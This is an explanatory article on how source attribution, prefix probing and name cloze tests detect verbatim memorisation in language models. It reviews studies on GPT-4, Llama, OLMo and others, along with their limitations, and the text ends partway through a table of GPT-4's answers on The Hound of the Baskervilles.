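# Source attribution and cloze tests for verbatim memorisation in language models

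## What does it mean to say that a model has memorised a text?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of what it generates is new, but some repeats passages from its training text word for word or nearly so. A model has memorised a training text verbatim when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store the text well enough for someone to recover its exact or near-exact wording.

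Source attribution and cloze tests are two ways of looking for memorised text. In source attribution, a tester shows the model a passage and asks which work or author it comes from. In a cloze test, the tester removes a word from a passage and asks the model to fill it in. Both tests only require querying the model, so they appeal to people who cannot inspect its training data. Both are easy to misread, because a model can often answer correctly without having memorised the passage.

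### How training text gets into a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous collection of text through the model, much of it from the web, and keep adjusting the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a model of this kind that has been trained further and placed inside a larger system, which may also filter what users see.

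*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation and copyright, gives the example of the words "once upon a". A model whose training data included fairy tales will probably continue with "time", which doesn't identify a particular tale because a great many contain the phrase. But the same training process can also raise the probability of a sequence that appears in only one text, especially if the data include many copies of it. Pretraining does not distinguish between a common phrase and a sequence from a single text, and a tester who sees only the correct next word cannot tell which of them the model has learned.

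Testers have more access to some models than to others. The training corpus of the open OLMo 2 models is public, so anyone can check whether it contains a passage. With open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, anyone can download the weights and compute the probability of any word in any context, even without a list of the training texts. Access to commercial models is usually more limited. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that researchers measuring memorisation in them often do not know the training data and have to work with substitutes. When Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in characters' names missing from novels, for *Speak, Memory*, OpenAI's interface also did not return word probabilities, so they had only the models' answers.

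### Four different claims

Suppose someone says that a model "knows" *A Christmas Carol*. That could mean any of the following:

- The text of the story was in the training data (training membership).
- The model can supply facts about the story, for instance that Scrooge is a miser and that his dead partner was called Marley.
- The model can recognise a passage, in the sense of connecting it with the story when nobody has mentioned the title.
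- The model can recover the wording, so that it supplies what Dickens wrote when the tester leaves it out.

People often confuse training on a text, knowing facts about it, recognising it and memorising it, but evidence for one is frequently poor evidence for another. Knowing that a text was in the training data tells us very little about what the model's weights retain. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that models do not memorise all of their training data and that no single procedure extracts everything they have memorised. A model that cannot reproduce a text may therefore still have trained on it. Reviews, encyclopaedia entries and plot summaries contain facts about famous stories, so a model could answer questions about Scrooge even if Dickens's own text had never been in its data. A model can also recognise a passage from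 a single proper name.

Recovered wording is the strongest of these claims. If the wording comes from memory, then that passage, or a near-copy of it, was in the training data. This does not show that the rest of the text was there too. A book's much-quoted opening line, for example, may have come from web pages that do not contain the rest of the book.

### A definition of memorisation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation for a legal audience, but their definition draws on the technical literature and also works well outside the law. A model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They deliberately set no numerical thresholds for "near-exact" and "substantial", because the right threshold differs between text, images and music.

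Memorisation must involve a specific piece of training data, which excludes much of what people loosely call memory. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the distinction with two AI-generated images. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced a slightly grainy copy of a particular photograph in its training set, which is memorisation. DALL·E 3 produced a recognisable Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. This is not memorisation, however well the model has learned what Darth Vader looks like, because no such picture existed for it to copy. Similarly, a convincing new paragraph in the style of Dickens would not be memorisation.

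On this definition, memorisation is a property of the weights, whether or not anyone ever prompts the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann call it regurgitation when a model generates a near-exact copy for any reason, and extraction when the user was trying to get that copy. Researchers almost always test for memorisation by examining outputs and inferring what the weights contain.

Some critics doubt that the text is in the model in any interesting sense. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles. The economist Tyler Cowen joked in reply that one could equally find the paper's lead article on a toothpick, given exact enough instructions about where to look and how to translate what one saw. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison because a model, unlike a toothpick, encodes features of its training data. But in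 Cowen's example the instructions could supply the article's wording, and a prompt could do the same, so every test has to show that the wording comes from the model's weights.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran a test that fails that condition completely. They gave a chat version of OLMo 2 passages to repeat, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it succeeded equally often with both. When the prompt contains the whole passage, a perfect copy is not evidence of memorisation. The *Times*, by contrast, alleged that prompts containing between a sentence and several paragraphs of an article produced hundreds of further words from it, nearly unchanged.

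### The basic extraction test

The usual way to look for memorised wording is prefix probing, in which the tester gives the model the start of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, defined this test in a form that later work has largely kept. A string *s* that follows a prefix *p* of *k* tokens somewhere in the training data is "extractable with *k* tokens of context" if the model, given *p*, produces *s* exactly under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding means that the software chooses the most probable token at every step. The prefix and the string are usually 50 tokens each, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the same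 split to books.

A 50-token ending is long enough that a model is unlikely to get every token right from its general grasp of English alone. In the training data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 25 words on average, which is longer than a typical English sentence. If a model without memorisation guessed each token correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would complete a 10-token ending correctly with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. For a 50-token ending, the probability would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%.

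Real text is less regular than that, but a model can still reproduce short endings without having memorised them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

A model can sometimes guess even a 50-token continuation exactly. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to two older models of similar size, a GPT-Neo model trained on the texts in question and a GPT-2 model trained on a different collection. The GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the prompts exactly. The GPT-2 model completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. The 40% is not an estimate of how much of its training data the GPT-Neo model had memorised, because the sample deliberately favoured text with many duplicates. The result also depends on the length of the prefix. The largest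 GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the sampled sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

Requiring an exact match is also a harsh standard. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, differed from Fitzgerald's text only in having an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. An exact-match test counts this as a failure, so many researchers now also count near-exact matches or compute the probability of the original wording directly, which requires access to the model's probabilities.

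### Where cloze tests come from

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. He took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the mind's tendency to complete an unfinished shape. The tester deletes every *n*th word of a passage, readers fill in the blanks, and only the author's own word counts as correct (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026, *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*).

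Taylor's test thus treated a high score as a sign that the text was easy to predict. A tester looking for memorisation takes the same score as a sign that the model has stored the text, which works only where the missing word is hard to predict. Predictability depends heavily on context. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, describe an experiment with 216 sets of sentences, where the sentences in each set led up to the same word from different contexts. People supplied that word about 91% of the time when the context made it highly predictable and about 1% of the time when the context gave little hint of it. For the word "glasses", the predictable version began "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", and the unpredictable one began "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear".

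### One passage, three tests

The opening of Dickens's *A Christmas Carol in Prose*, published in 1843 and long out of copyright, can be used for all three kinds of test. The table includes two cloze items because the result depends heavily on which word is removed.

| Test | What the tester gives the model | Correct answer | The least that a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | "Marley was dead: to begin with. There is no doubt whatever about that." Which work is this from, and who wrote it? | *A Christmas Carol*, by Charles Dickens | A link between the name Marley and the story |
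| Cloze (name) | "____ was dead: to begin with. There is no doubt whatever about that." | Marley | One fact about how the story opens, or a lucky guess |
| Cloze (ordinary word) | "Marley was dead: to begin with. There is no ____ whatever about that." | doubt | Familiarity with English |
| Prefix probing | "Marley was dead: to begin with." | "There is no doubt whatever about that." | Seven words in the right order, from memory or by a good guess at a stock phrase |

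A model can answer the attribution question without recalling any of Dickens's wording, because the tester has already supplied it. Somebody who had only seen a film of the story could answer. When the tester removes the name, the model has to produce one missing word, but it could have learned that word from a plot summary. Removing "doubt" is close to worthless as a test of memory, because hardly any other word fits. A better choice is "ironmongery", a few lines later, where Dickens calls the coffin-nail "the deadest piece of ironmongery in the trade". Knowing general English is much less help in guessing that word, though the mention of nails still narrows the options.

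Prefix probing requires the most of the model, but this example is still a weak test, because seven words fall far short of the 50-token standard and form a fairly common sentence. A serious test would continue into the details of Marley's burial, where a model that was guessing would soon go wrong. It would also have to allow for differences between editions. Another Project Gutenberg text of *A Christmas Carol* has a comma after "dead" where the first has a colon, so a model that reproduced the comma would match only one of them. This is a good reason to accept near-exact copies.

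### Who uses these tests

Researchers who evaluate models worry about contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. A model that has already seen a benchmark's questions and answers can score well by recalling them, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new questions. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that found text from standard language-processing tests in C4, a large collection of web pages that developers have used for training.

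Scholars who use models to study literature face a similar problem. Chang and colleagues found that GPT models were better at estimating a novel's year of first publication, and how much time passes in a scene, when they had memorised the novel. Accuracy on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* is therefore a bad guide to accuracy on a little-known novel of the same decade.

Parties to copyright disputes care about the wording itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law, but they take no position on whether such a copy infringes. OpenAI publicly responded to the *Times* that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. In such a dispute, evidence that a model recognises an article or can summarise it does not establish a copy. A literary scholar may still drop a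 novel from a test set on that evidence alone, because familiarity with the plot can distort the results even if the model cannot reproduce a single sentence.

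## How does the name cloze test work, and what did it find?

In 2023, Chang and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 fill in names missing from novels to work out which books the two models had memorised, a task they called a name cloze. They used names because knowing English helps with most gaps in a text but gives little help with a character's name. Several later teams have copied the task, usually with changes, some of which affect the scores a good deal.

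### Building the test

The experiment covered 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Ninety-one were novels from before 1923, which the team took from Project Gutenberg. The other 480 were Pulitzer Prize nominees, bestsellers, novels by Black authors, English-language fiction from outside the US and UK, and genre fiction such as horror and romance. The team bought printed copies of these, scanned them and converted the scans to text.

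They then ran BookNLP, a program that finds the names in a book, on every text. They kept passages of 40 to 60 tokens that consisted of whole sentences and contained one personal name and no other named entity (a person, place or organisation mentioned by name). They drew 100 of these passages at random from each book and left out books with fewer than 100.

One item comes from E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The narrator is about to interview a man she knows nothing about, and she looks through her questions, "inwardly cursing ____ for not providing me with a brief biography". GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing name, Kate, although the passage gives no clue to it.

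The researchers told the model that it had seen the passage in its training data and asked it for the proper name that fills the gap. They couldn't know whether it had seen a given passage, and made this claim only to get an answer. The prompt specified a single word, ruled out pronouns and required a guess even if the model was uncertain. It included two solved examples to show the answer format. A book's score was the fraction of its 100 passages for which the model gave the missing name. Running everything through both models cost about $400.

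A score based on 100 passages is fairly rough. If a model could fill in half of all the suitable gaps in a book, its score on a random 100 of them would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. GPT-4 scored 0.61 on *Dracula* and 0.57 on *1984*, a difference small enough to be sampling error. The difference between either score and a book's score of 0.02 is far too large for that.

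### How well could someone do by guessing?

Chang and colleagues give two baselines. Always answering "Mary", the most common name across all the items, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the paper's authors also took the test, using only the information in each passage, and scored 0%.

The 0% human baseline is weak because it comes from only one person. That person was also told to work from the passage alone, so the score measures how well someone can guess names from context and is little guide to what a well-read person would remember. Most people who know *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* would surely get some of its names right.

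The "Mary" figure has a different weakness because it averages over all 571 books. Within a single novel, one character's name may fill a large share of the gaps, so a model that recognises the novel can score well by always answering with the main character's name.

### What the models scored

GPT-4 correctly filled in 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* novel, 74% in *The Scarlet Letter*, 72% in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and 70% in Jane Austen's *Emma*. ChatGPT did much worse on the same books, scoring 82% on *Alice*, 43% on *Harry Potter* and 10% on *Emma*.

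Scores drop quickly below the most famous titles. Among books published after 1928, which were generally still in copyright in the US, *1984* scored 57% and *The Hunger Games* 48%, but the fiftieth book scored only 7%. Twelve of the top 20 in this group are science fiction or fantasy. The averages by category show the same steep drop.

| Category | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
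| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

In most categories, ChatGPT scored barely above the 0.6% it would have got by always answering "Mary". GPT-4 did better, but still scored only 2% or 3%. These figures are from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

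### A check against known training data

OpenAI had not published its training data, so outsiders could not check whether it included a high-scoring book. Chang and colleagues could check this for BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in masked words. They gave BERT the same passages without the instructions, mainly to see how often an ordinary language model would guess the right name. It scored close to zero on almost every book, but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

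Google had trained BERT on Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The creators of BookCorpus described it as a collection of free books by unpublished authors, so it should not have included a bestseller. The researchers searched a public copy and found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, probably because James had first posted the story on a fan fiction site around 2009. They also found Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*, on which BERT had scored 7% and 5%.

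This is the paper's best evidence that an unexpectedly high score can reveal that a book was in the training data, but it covers only one model and a handful of books. A tester using a 10% threshold would have missed both *Outlander* and *The Lost Symbol*.

### Where the wrong answers came from

Because the prompt required a guess, the models also produced many wrong names. Chang and colleagues asked whether these names came disproportionately from books the models had memorised.

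They called the top tenth of books by GPT-4's score "memorised" and the bottom tenth "not memorised". For each group they collected the names most closely tied to its books, using a statistic (pointwise mutual information) that is high when a name occurs in one book far more than its overall frequency would predict. This gave them a set *S* of names from memorised books and an equally large set *U* of names from the others, with no overlap. They then looked only at errors on the remaining books, which had contributed to neither set, and calculated

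log [ P(guess is in *S*, given an error) / P(guess is in *U*, given an error) ].

A value of zero would mean that wrong guesses fell in the two sets equally often. It was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, wrong guesses came from *S* nearly four times as often as from *U*. To test whether this could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the names between the two sets and recalculated the value. The shuffled names almost never produced values as high as the real ones (*p* < 0.0001).

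Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorised books "bleeds out into other narrative contexts". That may well be right, but the model could also be biased towards common names. Famous English novels have many characters called Alice, Emma and Tom, names that are also common outside the novels, so this bias would also make the model choose more often from *S*. Shuffling the names does not rule this out.

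### Scores and copies on the web

Earlier work had shown that models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in their training data. Chang and colleagues could not count copies in OpenAI's data, so they searched for text from each book on Google, on Bing, in C4 and in the Pile, another large public collection of training text. They sampled ten passages per book and searched for an exact ten-word string from each passage.

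They compared the average number of hits with GPT-4's scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with Google hits was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works. Bing and C4 gave similar figures, while the Pile gave 0.84 for the older works and 0.21 for the later ones.

The relationship is loose, as some individual books show. Ten-word strings from *Alice* averaged 2,590 Google hits and those from *Harry Potter* averaged 3,074, yet GPT-4 scored 22 points higher on *Alice*. Strings from *Anne of Green Gables* averaged 279 hits and those from *The Hunger Games* averaged 92, but GPT-4's scores on them were only six points apart.

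This correlation does not show that web copies caused the memorisation. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity increases both. A widely read novel has more copies online, but also more copies in collections of pirated books and more quotations in academic articles, and any of these could have reached the training data. Many of the hits for copyrighted books were on sites such as Goodreads, Course Hero and LitCharts, so a model could have learned some of these passages from excerpts without training on the whole book.

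### Effects on other tasks

Chang and colleagues used two tasks that literary scholars care about to test whether this would distort research that uses the models.

In the first experiment, the models estimated the year of a random 250-word passage. For the tenth of books with the highest name cloze scores, GPT-4's estimate was off by 0.6 years on average. For the lowest tenth, it was off by 14.5 years. ChatGPT's average errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years, and it declined to give a date more often for books with lower name cloze scores.

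An average error of seven months is far too small for GPT-4 to have been judging by style and vocabulary alone. But the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 had memorised the passage's wording. As the researchers point out, it could have recognised the passage as *Pride and Prejudice* and recalled that the novel came out in 1813.

The researchers chose their other task to get around this. GPT-4 had to estimate how much time passes within each 250-word passage, which no encyclopaedia entry will supply. Human annotators, who did not know which book a passage came from or which group it belonged to, made their own estimates for comparison. GPT-4's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' for the best-known tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth, but the samples were small and the difference was not statistically significant. For the top and bottom fifths, the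 correlations were almost the same (0.47 and 0.46). If familiarity helps with this task at all, it seems to do so only for the most famous books.

### Llama 3 and the speakers of quotations

Michel, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, raised the same concern about another literary task. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to identify which character speaks each line of dialogue in a hand-labelled collection of 28 novels, most of them classics, with 37,131 quotations. On the 22 novels in the collection's first release, Llama 3 attributed 90.6% of quotations correctly, against 78.5% for the best earlier system. Memorisation was an obvious possible explanation, since the model had very probably trained on many of these novels.

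Llama 3 averaged 4% on the name cloze across all 28 novels and scored zero on about half of them. *Alice* was an outlier at 47%, and without it the average drops to about 2%. Llama 3 got no names right on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 had scored 42%.

Michel and colleagues took this as a sign that the name cloze does not work for this model. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because a small model can train on *Dorian Gray* and retain hardly any of its wording, in which case zero is the correct result. On the 16 novels that Chang and colleagues had also used, Llama 3's name cloze scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of copies in C4, so the scores were not just noise.

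Still, they wanted a more sensitive test, and devised one that they call corrupted-speaker guessing. It works as follows:

1. Take a quotation along with the ten sentences before it and the ten after it.
2. Replace the speaker's name throughout with another name of the same gender that does not occur in the book. In a passage from *Persuasion*, for instance, Anne Elliot becomes Emma.
3. Give the model the altered passage with the book's real title and author, and ask who is speaking.

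A model that follows the passage will answer "Emma". If it answers "Anne", it must have got the name from somewhere else, and Michel and colleagues count that answer as memorisation. On *Dorian Gray*, Llama 3 gave the original name 22% of the time and the replacement 48% of the time. On *Alice*, it gave the original name only 12% of the time, even though its name cloze score on that book was high.

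The two tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Corrupted-speaker guessing supplies the title and author, so a model that knows who the characters in *Persuasion* are could answer "Anne" without remembering a line of the book. Michel and colleagues included the title to detect weaker traces of memory, but this makes a high score less reliable evidence that the model remembers the wording.

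Neither measure explained Llama 3's success at attributing quotations. Across the novels, its overall accuracy correlated only weakly with its name cloze scores (0.15) and with how often it restored original names (0.09). Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the model followed the altered passage (0.52). Michel and colleagues conclude that memorisation was not the main reason for the model's performance, though with so few novels they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also found no sign that the model had memorised the collection's answer key.

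As a last check, they labelled a new novel published after Llama 3's training data ended. The model scored zero on both memorisation tests, as expected, and attributed 97.9% of the quotations correctly. The older system got 98.5% on the same book but only about 79% on the classics, so the new novel was evidently much easier. The result shows that Llama 3 can attribute quotations in a book it has never seen, but not how much of its lead on the classics would remain without memory.

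### Scores for later models

Newer models have not all scored higher than GPT-4 did in 2023, mainly because later teams changed the books and the passages. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) used 20 well-known novels, half of them still in copyright. On the English passages, GPT-4o scored 38.6%. The largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) scored 33.1%, the middle size 22.8% and the smallest (8 billion) 8.5%. On books from 2024, which the models had probably not seen, scores were close to zero.

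Srivastava and colleagues also balanced the names in the passages they picked from each book. They had noticed that common names such as Alice took up too many of the items in the 2023 test, which makes a high score easier to get. GPT-4's 98% on *Alice* therefore probably overstates how many individual sentences it had memorised.

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) ran a far larger test, on 12,916 books. Most of the books were obscure, and about 70% of those with a recorded genre were non-fiction. Average scores were 11% for GPT-4o, 12% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14% for Claude 3 Haiku, 15% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 4%.

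These averages look surprisingly high next to the 2% or 3% that GPT-4 got on most categories of fiction. One likely reason is that Jia and Nagaraj removed the names of places, organisations and vehicles as well as people. In a history book, the sentence around a missing city or government agency often reveals the name. For comparison, they cite the 0% that a person scored in 2023, but that person was filling in characters' names in fiction and would very likely have done better on Jia and Nagaraj's items.

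Jia and Nagaraj were mainly interested in Books3, a collection of roughly 196,000 pirated books that at least some developers have used for training. About half their sample was in it. Books in Books3 may be more popular to begin with, so comparing the two halves directly would be misleading. Instead, they used a book's year of publication to predict whether it was in the collection, since Books3 contains a great many books from certain years, especially 2011 to 2014. By this method, inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-4o's score by 2.3 percentage points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 2.8, more than a fifth of their averages. The effect was about one point for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama, and undetectable for the smaller Llama. It was strongest for little-known books.

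The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, dismisses the headline figure as an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. Jia and Nagaraj concede that the name cloze is a narrow measure. Their method also assumes that, after accounting for popularity, a book's publication year affects its score only by affecting whether the book is in Books3. This is doubtful for the newest books in the sample, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021 and the model would do badly on a book from 2022 whether or not anyone had pirated it.

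The choice of text matters even more outside books. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) tried the name cloze on scientific papers from arXiv and on Wikipedia articles. They compared text from 2020, which they assumed the models had trained on, with text from after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o filled in 61% of the names in the older papers and 50% in the newer ones, but with about 100 passages of each kind, that gap could be due to chance. On Wikipedia, it scored 80% on both the older and newer text.

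| Text | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 well-known novels (Srivastava and colleagues) | 38.6% | 22.8% |
| 12,916 books, mostly obscure (Jia and Nagaraj) | 11% | 15% |
| Scientific papers newer than the model's training data (Janicki and colleagues) | 50% | 38.5% |
| Wikipedia articles in versions newer than the training data (Janicki and colleagues) | 80.3% | 65.7% |

Both models did better on text they could not have seen than on famous novels they had almost certainly trained on. The Wikipedia figures need some caution because the models had probably seen older versions of the articles. The papers were entirely new, but their passages were easy because they were longer than those in the 2023 test and could contain other names, so a model could often infer the missing one. Across the six models that Janicki and colleagues tested, the name cloze separated old text from new little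 better than chance.

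## Can a model fill in the right name without remembering the sentence?

Chang and colleagues introduce the name cloze with two passages that GPT-4 completed correctly, but a well-informed guesser could have filled in both names. In one passage, after heavy rain, "____ and his family went to the farm with baskets of seed-yams". The missing name is Okonkwo, the main character of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. The yams and hoes in the passage suggest a West African village, and *Things Fall Apart* is probably the most famous English-language novel set in one, so Okonkwo is the obvious guess.

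The other passage is about the interview in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Anyone who recognises the scene from a plot summary may know that the narrator is standing in for her flatmate, Kate.

A model can therefore guess the name by recognising the book from the passage's vocabulary, style or events, then choosing a character who is likely to appear there, not necessarily the main one. Jia and Nagaraj illustrate the test with a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, in which a speaker remarks that satyr emotions may differ from human ones and the missing name belongs in "____ pulled his feet up onto the branch". The answer is Grover, the hero's best friend, who is a satyr. To answer this, a model needs to know the characters but does not need to have memorised Riordan's prose.

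### Clues that the filter missed

Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) came across this problem in *Remember to Forget*, where they repeated the name cloze on models that anyone can download. They reused the 57,100 English items from 2023 and made 57,500 similar ones from 575 French books.

Most scores were very low. On the English items, three models from the French company Mistral averaged just under 1%. OLMo 7B, Llama 2 7B and two Pythia models averaged between 0.01% and 0.27%, which is worse than answering "Mary" every time. GPT-4 had averaged 6.81% across all the books and ChatGPT 2.51%. The best model in French was CamemBERT, a French model in the BERT family. Its first choice was right less than 1% of the time in every genre. In children's books, its best genre, the right name was among its top five choices only 4.8% of the time.

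A model that scores below the "Mary" rate may not have understood the task. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B further on name cloze items from public-domain novels, so that it could learn how to answer from whatever it had memorised. Its average score rose only from 0.83% to 0.89%, and they concluded that misunderstanding the prompt was not why open models fail. That conclusion is reasonable for Mistral 7B, but they did not run this test on any of the models that had scored below the "Mary" rate.

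The open models did relatively well on the same kinds of book as GPT-4. Mistral 7B averaged 3.5% on science fiction and fantasy, 2.2% on novels from before 1923 and under 0.7% on everything else. Zhang and colleagues read the fantasy items closely and found that many clues remained after filtering. BookNLP was supposed to exclude any passage with a second name, but it had missed "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort" in some *Harry Potter* passages. Other passages contained words such as "Muggles", which are not names but occur in hardly any other fiction.

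A passage's style can also reveal which book it comes from. In one item, Hagrid speaks in his usual dialect ("look at yer mum!"), and someone then asks him, "So what is ____?" In the novel, Harry is asking about Quidditch, a sport that BookNLP had evidently mistaken for a person.

Invented vocabulary may explain part of the high scores for fantasy and science fiction, though GPT-4 did just as well on pre-1923 novels, most of which have no such words. Zhang and colleagues do not count how many items contain such clues, so their effect on the scores is unknown.

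Chang and colleagues found that models tended to score higher on books with more copies on the web. Across all the English books, the rank correlation between scores and Google hits was 0.54 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for Mistral 7B. This does not show that the models remembered the sentences either, because a much-copied book is easier to memorise but also easier to recognise, and both would produce the correlation.

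### How far could guessing get a model?

Zhang and colleagues found that the main character was the right answer to 29.48% of the English items (about 16,800). A model that recognised every book and always named its main character would therefore have scored more than four times GPT-4's overall average.

Suppose that a model recognises the book in 80% of passages, names the main character each time and gets everything else wrong. Its expected score is

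0.80 × 0.2948 ≈ 0.24,

or about 24%, without remembering a single sentence. GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on the pre-1923 novels.

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 was guessing, but the match proves nothing by itself. The 80% is an assumption that I could have set at any value, and the 29.48% comes from all 571 books, not from the 91 in question. Different mixtures of memory and guessing also lead to the same average. If a model remembers the missing name in a fraction *a* of passages, recognises the book in a fraction *r* of the rest, and the main character is the answer to a fraction *m* of the items, its expected score is

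*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *m*.

With *m* at 0.2948, all of these combinations give 24.4%:

| Passages where the model remembers the name | Of the rest, passages where it recognises the book |
|---|---|
| 24.4% | 0% |
| 18.4% | 25% |
| 11.3% | 50% |
| 1.1% | 80% |

An average across books is also the wrong thing to compare, because one name recurs much more often in some books than in others. Suppose two novels have 100 gaps each. The heroine's name fills 60 gaps in the first, while no name fills more than 10 in the second, which has a large cast. A model that scores 40% on the first does worse than if it had answered with the heroine's name every time. The same score on the second means that at least 30 of its correct answers were names other than the most common one. Each book therefore needs its own base rate. The simplest is the share of gaps filled by the book's most common name, which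 a tester can calculate from the answer key without running a model.

Testing models on new books cannot replace this calculation. The models that Srivastava and colleagues tested correctly filled in 1.5% of the names in novels from 2024. That is a fair estimate of how often they guess right in a book they do not recognise. But a model cannot recognise a book that was not in its training data, so a near-zero score on new novels does not rule out that it recognises famous ones and guesses the names without remembering the sentences.

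### The trouble with Alice

*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* has the highest score in the 2023 experiment, 98% for GPT-4, and is also the book where guessing is easiest. The story follows Alice from beginning to end, and most of the other characters go by descriptions, such as the White Rabbit and the Mock Turtle. Because the test only uses one-word personal names, few other names could be the answer.

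Srivastava and colleagues noticed this, but neither they nor Chang and colleagues report how many of the 100 answers were "Alice". That number determines how much of GPT-4's 98% score could have come from repeating the name. If it was 95, GPT-4 could have scored 95% that way, and only three correct answers would need another explanation. If it was 60, GPT-4 must have got at least 38 of the other 40 right, which it could not have done by answering "Alice" every time.

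*Alice* was also the top book for almost every model that Zhang and colleagues examined. They attribute this to the book's fame and the number of copies in the training data, but a missing name that is easy to guess would have the same effect.

Srivastava and colleagues say they balanced the names in their test only for books with more than 100 usable passages. *Alice* had 46, so they probably didn't balance its names, even though it best illustrates the problem.

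### What can wrong answers show?

Two models can get the same score in different ways. Suppose the main character is the answer to 30 of a book's 100 items. A model that always gives that name scores 30%, and so does a model that remembers 30 sentences scattered through the book. But the first model wrongly gives the main character's name for the other 70 items, while the second gets some minor characters right.

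Zhang and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers for *The Silmarillion*, J. R. R. Tolkien's history of the early ages of Middle-earth. The correct answer to eight items was "Melkor", the name of the main villain, but ChatGPT never gave it. It answered "Aragorn" four times, always wrongly. Aragorn is a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, so ChatGPT had apparently recognised Tolkien's world and picked a famous character from it.

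Srivastava and colleagues found similar substitutions. For example, the largest Llama 3.1 model answered "Charles" where the missing name was Mr Lorry, another character in *A Tale of Two Cities*. Across all their models, the most common wrong names on English passages were John, Tom, Elizabeth and Harry. The last three belong to characters in the novels tested, but all four are also common names, so models that had not recognised any of the passages could just as well have produced this list.

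Mistakes of this kind show that models sometimes guess from what they know of a book. But the prompt requires an answer even when a model doesn't remember the sentence, so its correct answers could still come from memory. A model that had memorised half of *The Silmarillion* might answer "Aragorn" for sentences from the other half.

GPT-4's answers for *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, on which it scored 59%, point both ways. Freethought Blogs' *guessing the next number* (2025) gives a selection from the published results:

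| Right answer | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|
| A neighbour of the Baskervilles | Holmes |
| "Halloa", a greeting that the filter had mistaken for a name (two items) | Holmes, both times |
| Lestrade, a detective (three items) | Lestrade, Watson and Lucy |
| Mortimer, a doctor (three items) | Never Mortimer |
| Holmes (several items) | Thurstan, Phileas and Stapleton, among others |

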